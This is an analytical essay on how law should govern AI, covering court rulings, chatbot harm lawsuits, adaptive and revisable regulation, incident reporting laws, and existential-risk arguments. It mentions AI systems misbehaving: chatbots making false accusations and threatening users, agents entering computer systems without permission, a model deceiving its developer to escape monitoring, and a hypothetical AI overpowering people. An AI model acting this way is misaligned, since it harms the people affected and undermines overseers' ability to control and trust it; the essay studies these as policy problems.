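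Dickinson accepts that technology sometimes requires legal innovation, but he thinks legislators usually do it badly. His main reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people and that much of it never gets written down. To regulate driverless cars well, legislators would have to understand sensors, software, how much risk people in each town will accept, how local drivers behave and how weather affects the roads. Some of this knowledge does not exist until somebody has to make a choice. Dickinson says nobody, including him, knew how much cover was right for him until he bought insurance for his new house.

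Judges don't have this knowledge either, but they decide one dispute at a time, on facts that both sides have strong reasons to bring out, so a mistake affects few people at first. Much of that advantage disappears when a high court's decision becomes a precedent for a whole state or country.

Dickinson also worries about capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Companies know more about their technology than legislators do, and each has far more at stake than any single voter. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a privacy act to head off a stricter ballot initiative, using some wording from lobbyists. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. But Dickinson acknowledges that the act expanded people's rights, so he goes too far when he concludes that the only alternative to the status quo is "whatever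 Google might wish the law to be".

Dickinson's third concern is that agencies struggle to update their own regulations because they must complete so many analyses and prepare for so many lawsuits. He admits that precise rules are easier to follow, and that most drivers would rather have a speed limit than a ban on driving unreasonably fast. But someone has to rewrite a precise rule when the facts change, whereas a judge can apply "reasonable care" to a vehicle nobody foresaw.

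He illustrates the danger of special statutes with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. Ten years later Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act made it a crime to exceed one's "authorized access", so an employee who checked private email at work might be breaking federal law. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase, ruling six to three that a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database.

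Much of the trouble came from a vague phrase, though Dickinson blames the attempt to legislate for a particular technology. He generally prefers broad wording because courts can work out its meaning over time. In this case, that took them 25 years after the 1996 amendment, and appeals courts contradicted each other for much of that period.

### A false accusation by ChatGPT

In American law, someone who publishes a false and damaging statement about another person is usually liable only if they were at least negligent. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that this rule applies even when no human wrote the statement. In 1983, for instance, a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that had changed a garage's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company would be liable if a defective design caused the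 falsehood, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, also in Georgia, tested these principles. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it wrongly replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon learned that this was false and did not publish it. In May 2025 a trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the statement as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages.

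The judge needed no new statute, as Dickinson would have predicted. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it depended heavily on the reader not believing what he read. It leaves open what would happen if an employer believed a similar statement and rejected a job applicant over it. Nor does it settle how careful an AI company must be, or how far a general warning protects the company when people rely on its product anyway.

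A lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, an American political activist, might have resolved some of these questions. He alleged that Meta's AI had falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that Meta had failed to correct the error after he complained. Meta settled with him in August 2025, so no court decided whether a company must fix its model after receiving such a complaint.

### Chatbots and the deaths of users

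Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. She argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

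In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the app's output was speech. She also accepted that the app could count as a product where a claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. This extended old law, because courts had often been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. To win, Garcia would still have had to prove that the design was defective and that it caused her son's death.

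She never had to, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. Other suits raise similar questions about general-purpose assistants. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits over suicides and psychological harm followed in November.

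Defenders of existing law rely on courts to adapt it case by case, and settlements interrupt that process. The family receives something and the company may become more careful, but a settlement sets no precedent that other companies must follow. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) praise litigation because it brings out facts about failures that nobody drafting a statute could have anticipated. That benefit is much smaller when the parties settle before trial, since most of the evidence may never become public.

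### Harms that courts handle badly

Even when the victim is known, it can be impossible to prove who or what caused an injury. Dickinson imagines a driverless car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a programming choice, poor training data or several systems interacting in a way nobody foresaw. He also cites real disputes, including one over a driver who died when his Tesla, on autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. His family blamed the design, and Tesla blamed the driver's inattention.

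Courts could deal with this by making manufacturers strictly liable. They could also presume carelessness in the kind of accident that normally happens only through carelessness, and leave the defendant to prove otherwise. In 2013 a federal judge let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a more unusual test, which Dickinson also describes. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm at a task than the weighted average of everyone who performs it, human or machine. Suppose people drive 90% of all miles and injure 2 people per million miles, while AI systems drive the rest and injure 1. The average is

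0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9,

so a system that injures 1.5 people per million miles passes. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1 and the same system fails. The standard thus becomes stricter as the technology improves, without anyone rewriting it.

Dickinson does not choose among these options. He thinks the important point is that the law has long experience with such choices, and that private insurance can cover losses that are nobody's fault. But the choice determines who pays for accidents, and a move from negligence to strict liability would be new law in Friedman's sense. Insurance compensates victims, but it does not necessarily give the manufacturer a reason to fix the defect.

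Courts are also poorly suited to small harms spread across many people. If a billing program wrongly takes $5 from each of two million customers, the total loss is $10 million, but no single customer would gain by hiring a lawyer. Group lawsuits help with some of these cases. Dickinson also points to consumer protection agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against misleading website designs like a countdown timer for a sale that has no deadline. This is a good answer where the agency has enough staff, though Dickinson mentions that its ability to police such designs is limited. The agency's authority comes from a statute Congress passed in 1914, so the general law he defends includes legislation and agencies as well as judges' decisions.

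Some people never learn that anything has happened to them. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, made this problem central to his reply to Easterbrook, *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He asks the reader to imagine a shop where a guard writes down each customer's name and an employee follows them around, noting what they look at. Customers would notice and could leave. A website can record the same information unnoticed, so its visitors have no occasion to object, let alone sue.

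Lessig describes four things that limit what people do: law, social norms, prices and what he calls architecture. Architecture means walls and distances in a town and, online, the software and hardware that he calls code. A ban on selling pornography to minors, for instance, works much less well online, because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and a website's operator cannot. Leaving a law unchanged may therefore leave people with less protection than they had before. Lessig adds that companies can change their code and that governments can push them to do so.

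Easterbrook had come close to this point. He suggested that digital files could carry instructions about copying for programs to read and follow. He wanted private standards bodies to write those instructions, whereas Lessig stressed that governments could shape the code too. People cannot bring claims over harms that a product's design hides from them, so Lessig's argument shows that someone has to examine the design, though not that any particular early rule would be wise.

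Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts are sometimes slow, but they think delay can be better than locking in a mistake. This argument is more convincing for a technology that spreads slowly than for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom could suffer the same harm before an appeals court rules. A court's judgment also doesn't help much if the defendant has no money, and some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for.

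Dickinson and Frazier would accept narrow statutes for new risks that affect whole systems, if those statutes expire unless legislators renew them. They doubt that American politicians will write many, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. If they are right, that is also a problem for their own approach, which relies on the same politicians to fill the gaps that courts leave.

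## Rules designed to be revised

Dickinson and Frazier believe that voters reward visible action more than patient revision. If they're right, a law shouldn't depend on a later politician wanting to revise it. Advocates of adaptive regulation therefore propose writing revision into the rule, as a loop with four parts. Someone observes what the rule does in practice. A trigger, an event or measurement named in advance, obliges someone to reconsider the rule. Officials or legislators revise it and record what they learned, so that the next revision starts from better information.

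Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that legislators can change a rule when they know more, so governments have more than one chance to regulate AI and need not choose between acting too early and acting too late. They concede that revising rules is harder than it sounds, because agreeing on a rule takes so much effort that institutions prefer to leave it alone, even when new evidence counts against it.

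### The cost of staying correctable

The idea of designing rules to be revised goes back to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions corrigible. Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have reduced this advice to monitoring and searching for errors. Collingridge also wanted people to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that still perform tolerably when someone makes a mistake, and to avoid very large units. Similar advice applies to rules. If a law makes every company buy the same expensive equipment, lawmakers will find it hard to admit that the equipment was a mistake.

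Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objected that corrigibility has drawbacks. Monitoring costs money, and an error still does damage until somebody notices and corrects it.

A simple calculation shows when the expense is worthwhile. Suppose a rule will stay in force for ten years, and that if it is wrong it does 10 units of damage a year. Monitoring costs 1 unit a year and lets officials correct an error after three years. If the chance that the rule is wrong is 30%, the expected cost without monitoring is

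0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30,

and with monitoring it is

10 + (0.3 × 10 × 3) = 19.

If the chance of error is only 10%, the policy without monitoring costs 10 and the policy with it costs 13, so monitoring wastes money. The two policies cost the same when the chance of error is about 14%. Revisable rules therefore make the most sense when legislators know the least, as is usually the case with a new technology.

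### Planned adaptation in American agencies

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that already worked this way. A programme qualified if it had a prior commitment to reconsider an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

Researchers collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and only five qualified. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the initiatives, or because the initiatives dealt only with minor matters such as paperwork. Six of the initiatives excluded for these reasons were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other programmes changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its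 staff knew of no case in which anyone had used one to adjust a rule.

Presidential orders to review old regulations had achieved little. Presidents Carter, Reagan and Clinton all issued them, and in 1992 the first President Bush gave agencies 90 days to examine every rule they had. An economist who advised on that effort later found it hard to name a specific change that resulted.

The review of air-quality standards is the best developed of the five programmes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review each standard every five years, a detail added at the last minute. EPA scientists summarise the research on how a pollutant affects health, and outside specialists check the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend that the head of the agency change the standard.

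These reviews accompanied a large change in the rules on particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in polluted air. Regulators at first worried about visible black smoke and measured all suspended particles together. Studies later linked illness most strongly to the smaller particles, so the EPA moved to a standard for those less than 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to reduce uncertainty before the coming reviews. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation to the Clean Air Act, and one analyst attributed 90% of the Act's benefits to controlling particulates. Together, these figures would mean that particulate rules provide about two-thirds of the total.

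The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it has completed reviews of all six pollutants, relaxing some standards and tightening others. McCray and colleagues ask whether the agency would have been slower to focus on small particles without the reviews, but they can't show that it would have been. Wegener (2026), in *Evidence-First Regulation*, points out another weakness. Reviews start on a fixed schedule rather than when conditions change, so a discovery made just after one review may have to wait years for the next. He adds that most agencies lack the legal authority on which the EPA's process depends.

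Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid rules designed to be revised. It can seem unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule that officials may soon relax, and an agency that keeps changing its rules looks weak. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Businesses may also prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. In the cases that McCray and colleagues studied, the pressure for planned revision came from outside the agency, which suggests that a legislature has to require it when it writes the law.

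They also found that all five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide what to do about it. Few people will pay for research on a decision that everyone regards as closed, but a scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a reason to study the question, because somebody will soon need the answer.

Rowell and Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, September 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for any emerging technology, because regulators start with little information while the technology keeps changing. It makes separate recommendations for extreme risks and for companies that evade rules.

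### How much of the loop European law contains

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) assesses eight EU laws on the digital economy, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against 14 criteria. Three criteria cover monitoring, three cover triggers, four cover the means of revision, and four cover who learns and who may ask for a change.

Nearly all of the eight laws require periodic reviews, typically every three to five years, and most require regulators to monitor some of the laws' effects. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is the only one that gives regulators something close to a continuous feed of data. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, a law to support semiconductor production, define indicators for judging whether the law is working. The Chips Act's indicators include private investment and the venture capital that small firms receive. Under all eight laws, only the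 European Commission can start a formal revision, not member states or national agencies.

The EU's AI Act provides for its own revision better than most laws do. The Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and most other parts every four years. A board of national representatives can recommend amendments. But changing the definition of an AI system requires the full legislative process.

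Schrepel read legal texts but did not study what officials did with them, and practice can differ greatly from the text, as the six American review promises that nobody could confirm show. He is also a little hard on the drafters, because the EU treaties already reserve most legislative proposals to the Commission, so it would control formal revision whatever the eight laws said. His remedy would therefore have to be a right to demand a review. For example, he suggests that member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could petition for one when they see a rule failing.

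### Reporting and investigating failures

A regulator can't respond to failures that nobody reports. Incident reporting rules require companies to tell an authority about certain events so that it can look for patterns no single company could see. American drug regulation shows how such a system can fail. The Food and Drug Administration long relied on doctors to report the side effects of approved drugs. McCray and colleagues explain that a busy doctor had to suspect the drug was causing the problem, doubt their own choice of treatment, and take the time to write a report. The system also couldn't show how well a drug worked in ordinary use.

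Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
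| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
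| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a company discovers an incident on 1 March that falls under both New York's and California's laws, it will have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March.

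The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers a developer's loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers but does little damage may fall outside most of these definitions. Yet such near misses let people learn with the least harm, and aviation has long had a separate system for collecting reports of them.

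Reports describe what a company noticed, so someone may also have to investigate independently. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident. The board was once part of the transport department, which also contains the agency that certifies aircraft. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the certifying agency and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations about the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year. Staff from the certifying agency still help with some investigations, but the board excludes them when it decides the probable cause.

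The board can only recommend changes, but the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations, according to a congressional report that McCray and colleagues cite. That share is impressive, though a new warning label counts the same as a redesigned door. Investigators of AI failures would also need evidence comparable to wreckage and flight recorders. Companies would therefore have to keep detailed logs of what their systems did, and a rule requiring this has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

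### Deciding when and how to revise

A review clause sets a date by which someone must examine the rule. The review is due even if nothing dramatic has happened, and companies can prepare for it. But officials can satisfy many such clauses by publishing a report that changes nothing. Schrepel would require every review to end in either a specific proposal or a reasoned defence of the existing text.

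A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. This shifts the burden of proof from the rule's critics to its supporters, which is useful when the rule rests on a guess that may prove wrong within five years. But opponents can then end the rule by blocking the renewal vote, and a good safety rule could lapse during an unrelated political dispute. A legislature with dozens of expiring laws may also renew them all together without examining any.

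Legislators can also delegate the power to change parts of a law. The Commission can amend several of the AI Act's annexes without a new act of parliament, which is much faster than the ordinary process. EU law limits this power to non-essential elements because elected legislators should decide the rest. But this limit also means that delegated powers can't correct a basic mistake. For example, the Commission's power to update the 2021 draft's list of AI techniques did not help with general-purpose models.

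A regulatory sandbox lets a company use a new technology within set limits while the regulator observes. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists sandboxes, codes of practice and tests in real-world conditions among the instruments that could make the AI Act one of the EU's most adaptive digital laws. National authorities must report on their sandboxes each year. Some economists would cap the amount of a technology in use and raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

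A sandbox that suspends a rule for some companies lets the regulator see what they build without it. Other kinds of monitoring can measure accidents and compliance costs, but not the products that companies never developed because of the rule. The evidence from sandboxes is limited because the companies volunteered, know that officials are watching and usually serve few customers. A trial with 500 users will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

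Norway applied a similar idea to self-driving vehicles. Its law allows trials first and leaves the state to write permanent rules later. *Driverless, not thoughtless* (2026), a study of that law and the first trial under it, criticises the assumption that officials can settle whether the vehicles work before asking what kind of transport people want. It recommends "dual corrigibility", meaning that people should be able to correct the direction of development as well as individual decisions. The warning is fair, because officials who measure only collisions in a trial will not learn whether driverless cars are drawing passengers away from buses, and a good deal of money may depend on the cars by the time they ask.

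Automatic triggers remove the delay between evidence and action. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that take effect only if specified conditions are met. If AI destroys many jobs, for example, extra unemployment benefits would begin and taxes on the rich would rise. If employment grew, a different set of policies would apply. He would also use sliding scales that make requirements stricter as models become more powerful. He argues that this would give companies more stability, since they would know in advance what the law will require.

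Skladany says that politicians would no longer have to guess which path AI will take. But they would still have to guess the possible paths and write a suitable response to each, which brings back all the difficulties of legislating for hypothetical technologies. One of his proposals would ban companies from training models on research about human psychological weaknesses once AI reaches a chosen benchmark. Legislators would have to know today which benchmark will indicate an ability to manipulate people, and that the ban would reduce that ability. A trigger that requires an official to review the rule needs much less foresight than one that imposes a detailed remedy, but it acts more slowly. One compromise is a temporary, fairly simple restriction that begins automatically, followed by a decision on what to do next.

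### If-then commitments and Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have adopted a voluntary version of the trigger. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a stated precaution if its model reaches a stated capability. It might promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the public couldn't easily get that help. The company doesn't need to predict when this will happen, but it needs a test that will detect the capability in time. Skladany lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have made such promises. He considers them insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough.

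Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause development of more capable models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

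A defender of adaptive rules can't object merely because Anthropic revised its policy. The company had a serious argument, since a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if less careful ones carry on. But the exception applies when companies are in a close race, which is also when they are most tempted to neglect safety. And Anthropic could remove the promise that restrained it. A law could bind all the competitors within its reach, which would weaken the reason for the exception, and it would leave the decision to revise with someone who doesn't profit from the outcome. It would still not bind developers in other countries.

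### A worked example: AI agents with internet access

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as searching websites, running code and sending messages. An agent can enter a computer system without the owner's permission, as agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The rule below is an illustration, and a real regulator would need better numbers. It defines each such entry as an intrusion and covers agents under test as well as those on sale.

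| Part | Content of the rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Intrusions per million tasks, counted every quarter, with outside auditors checking a random sample of logs |
| Reporting duty | Every intrusion within 72 hours, including harmless ones, and totals every quarter |
| Trigger | Ten intrusions in a quarter for a company whose agents perform 2 million tasks, or one intrusion that the company fails to stop within a day |
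| Default action | Within 24 hours the company limits the agent to a list of approved websites |
| Decision-maker | The head of the regulator decides within 30 days and publishes the reasons, using facts from a separate investigation unit |
| Review date | After 18 months, then every two years; the rule expires after six years unless legislators renew it |

The threshold of ten depends on how often intrusions normally happen. Suppose the usual rate is 2 per million tasks, so the company expects 4 in a quarter. If intrusions happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of ten or more in a normal quarter is then about 0.8%. With ten such companies, the regulator should expect a false alarm about once every three years.

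If the true rate rises fourfold, the company will cross the threshold in about 96% of quarters. If it only doubles, the chance is 28% per quarter, so several quarters could pass before anyone has to act. A threshold of eight would raise that chance to 55% but cause about two false alarms a year across the ten companies. The regulator's choice between these errors depends on how much harm a month of restricted access does compared with a few more intrusions.

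One flaw may lead hundreds of agents to attack the same target, and counting each agent separately would make the total meaningless. The rule should therefore count a connected series of intrusions as one and rely on the 24-hour trigger to catch large series.

The default action starts without a hearing, because an argument about whether to act could last longer than the danger. It is mild enough to reverse if the alarm was false. The company keeps its model and can still sell it for work that needs only the approved sites. If the regulator has not decided after 30 days, the restriction ends, unless the regulator publishes a reason to extend it, which it can do only once. Without this limit, an official could make the restriction permanent by doing nothing.

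Wegener recommends that when an agency issues a rule, it state what it has estimated and what it must learn from experience. Here the agency would publish its estimates of the normal rate of intrusions, the share that companies detect and the cost of the restriction. After 18 months it would compare those estimates with the records. It could then raise or lower the threshold, but only legislators could change the definition of an intrusion. The most informative figure might be the number of intrusions that victims discovered before the companies did. If that number is high, the reporting system doesn't work, and a low official total is little evidence that intrusions are rare.

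### Objections to revisable rules

People need to know what the law requires of them, and a rule that keeps changing makes this harder. Schrepel replies that a rule can change and still provide legal certainty, because companies can plan if they know when reviews will take place, what will trigger one and how any change will happen. This works well for the threshold in the example above, since a company can watch its own total approach ten. It works less well when a company is deciding whether to spend five years building a product, because the company will know that the rule may change but not what it will become. Long notice periods help, as do limits on how much a regulator can change at once. Small firms also find frequent changes harder to follow, so Schrepel would give them simpler forms and more time.

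Revision also creates more opportunities for capture. An industry that loses the first argument can return at every review, with more lawyers than its critics can afford, and McCray and colleagues suspect that this is why campaigners don't demand reviews more often. Governments can apply pressure too. When the Commission announced in late 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, The Regulatory Review noted that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which wanted lighter rules for American companies. Revision under such pressure may improve a law or damage it, but it counts as learning only if somebody has examined how the law performed. A duty to publish the evidence before proposing a change would at least show whether anyone had done so.

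Companies may also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger without becoming any safer. In the example, a company might split one task into five to make its rate look lower, define permission so broadly that few entries count as intrusions, or stop looking for intrusions. Random audits discourage this but give only rough figures. If auditors examine 1% of the logs and find one unreported intrusion, the best estimate is that the company missed about 100, but with only one case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to more than 500. To be more precise, auditors would need much larger samples or a way to pick out suspicious logs. Penalties should be much heavier for concealing an intrusion than for having one, since otherwise honest companies will look worse than dishonest ones.

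Rowell and Wiener call risks of this kind "reactive", because companies or users respond to the regulation by circumventing it or turning against it. They advise regulators to prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it. For AI agents, this could mean helping hospitals and banks strengthen their own defences, which would be useful even if some companies disobeyed the rule.

Delay is the objection with the most evidence. The EPA needed court orders to begin some of its reviews, even with a statutory deadline. Georgetown Law (2025) describes American regulation generally as poorly suited to experiments and sometimes out of date when it is issued. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains how waiting can defeat the purpose of learning. Agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, so they postpone it while they gather more. Meanwhile the young industry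 consolidates and gains political influence, and by the time the agency has its evidence, the companies are strong enough to resist. He gives fracking, e-cigarettes and driverless cars as examples.

A default action reduces this problem, because delay no longer favours the company that caused the alarm. A reporting duty also helps by forcing companies to hand over information the agency would otherwise take years to collect. Both have to be in place before the industry becomes powerful, so advocates of learning from failure must still win support for some early legislation. That legislation can be much more modest than a ban or a licensing system, and it relies on fewer guesses about what the technology will do.

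Adaptive rules don't help if the first failure is catastrophic. The rule for AI agents depends on intrusions starting small and on a regulator having 30 days to think. For technologies that might cause extreme harm, Rowell and Wiener recommend first specifying the extreme outcomes and then using scenarios to prepare for them. This requires the kind of speculation that adaptive rules were meant to make less necessary.

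## The case for acting before the first failure

People can improve a rule by learning from failures only if they can survive, study and repair those failures. Advocates of early action think a few technologies may not produce any failures of that kind.

Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which defined such risks as dangers that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. People normally handle a new danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Bostrom argued that this trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody gets a second attempt. The fact that humans haven't gone extinct is also poor reassurance, because anyone alive to consider it would find the same thing, whether earlier generations were careful or merely lucky.

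Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can test their methods of control only on systems too weak to overpower people. Those methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. They want governments to agree to stop the development of AI systems that could overpower people.

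Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on several other claims, including that someone will build such a system and that its aims will conflict with people's. Multiplying the probabilities of these claims may give a much lower figure than they would accept. But their argument shows that waiting for a failure is also a gamble, and people who favor waiting have to defend it like any other policy.

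Many irreversible harms leave survivors who can learn from them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't recall the copies. If people misuse the model, others can't undo the release, but they can learn from it before the next one. The case for early action is weaker for such harms than for extinction, and it depends on how much of the damage lasts.

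### When a demand for evidence prevents evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, including nominees from over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become hard to change while people waited to understand it, whereas the evidence dilemma also includes the harm that may happen in the meantime.

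*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments can make the problem worse by setting the standard of evidence too high. Its examples include the governor of California's veto of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that little scientific evidence showed such models could cause mass casualties. AI companies own much of the evidence that might settle the question, and they need not release it unless a rule requires them to.

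In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Other evidence is missing because some effects are hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases remain in how it describes different groups of people.

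Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal advice site which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer in court. This is a problem for anyone who would rely on existing law alone, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to make its product safer but also a reason not to write down what is wrong with it. A duty to document risks removes the option of leaving them unrecorded, at least for companies that obey it.

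Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because process rules usually cost less and produce information.

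They list 15 such measures, among them registering advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United Kingdom one. None of the seven governments they examined had adopted their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. California and New York have since passed reporting laws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an attempt to record what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends reporting by developers to generate evidence.

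Casper and colleagues sometimes underestimate the costs. They call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a registration form, but an independent risk assessment costs far more, and somebody has to decide, partly by guessing, which risks the assessor should look for. Still, a wrong guess does less damage in an assessment than in a ban.

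They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and they quote statements from those debates alongside recent ones about AI. The similarity is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. It doesn't show that the evidence on AI is sufficient, because people with honest doubts would use much the same words.

Developers may object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They are right if the government reads the evidence fairly. A nervous government might overreact to a report it would not otherwise have received, but keeping the public ignorant is a poor way to prevent that.

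None of these measures stops a dangerous project by itself. If the first failure could be too severe to recover from, somebody must also decide, before all the evidence is available, whether to go ahead.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area, a step that can be postponed but not undone. They showed that if better information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

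Suppose a new technology could be used for two periods. The probability that it is harmful is 0.2. It yields 10 units a period if it is safe and costs 30 a period if it is harmful, so its expected value for one period is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If people can withdraw the technology after one period, and using it shows whether it is harmful, they should deploy it now. The expected benefit is 2 in the first period. In the second, they continue only if it has proved safe, which adds an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of 10. If they wait and learn the truth by other means, the total is only 8, because they get nothing in the first period.

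The ranking changes if deployment is irreversible. Deploying now is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total, because people can't withdraw the technology even if it turns out to be harmful. Waiting while learning is still worth 8. Waiting without learning is worth only 2, because people face the same gamble with one less period to enjoy the benefits.

A small trial is another possibility. Suppose people deploy one-tenth of the technology and this reveals the truth. If the trial is irreversible too, they expect 0.2 in the first period. In the second, they expand a safe technology to full scale or remain stuck with one-tenth of a harmful one. The total is

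0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.6.

| First period | Total if reversible | Total if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 10 | 4 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Deploy one-tenth and learn the truth | 8.2 | 7.6 |

In the irreversible case, someone who ignores learning values deploying now at 4 and waiting at 2, so they deploy at once. The chance to learn adds an option value of 6 to waiting, bringing it to 8 and making it the better choice.

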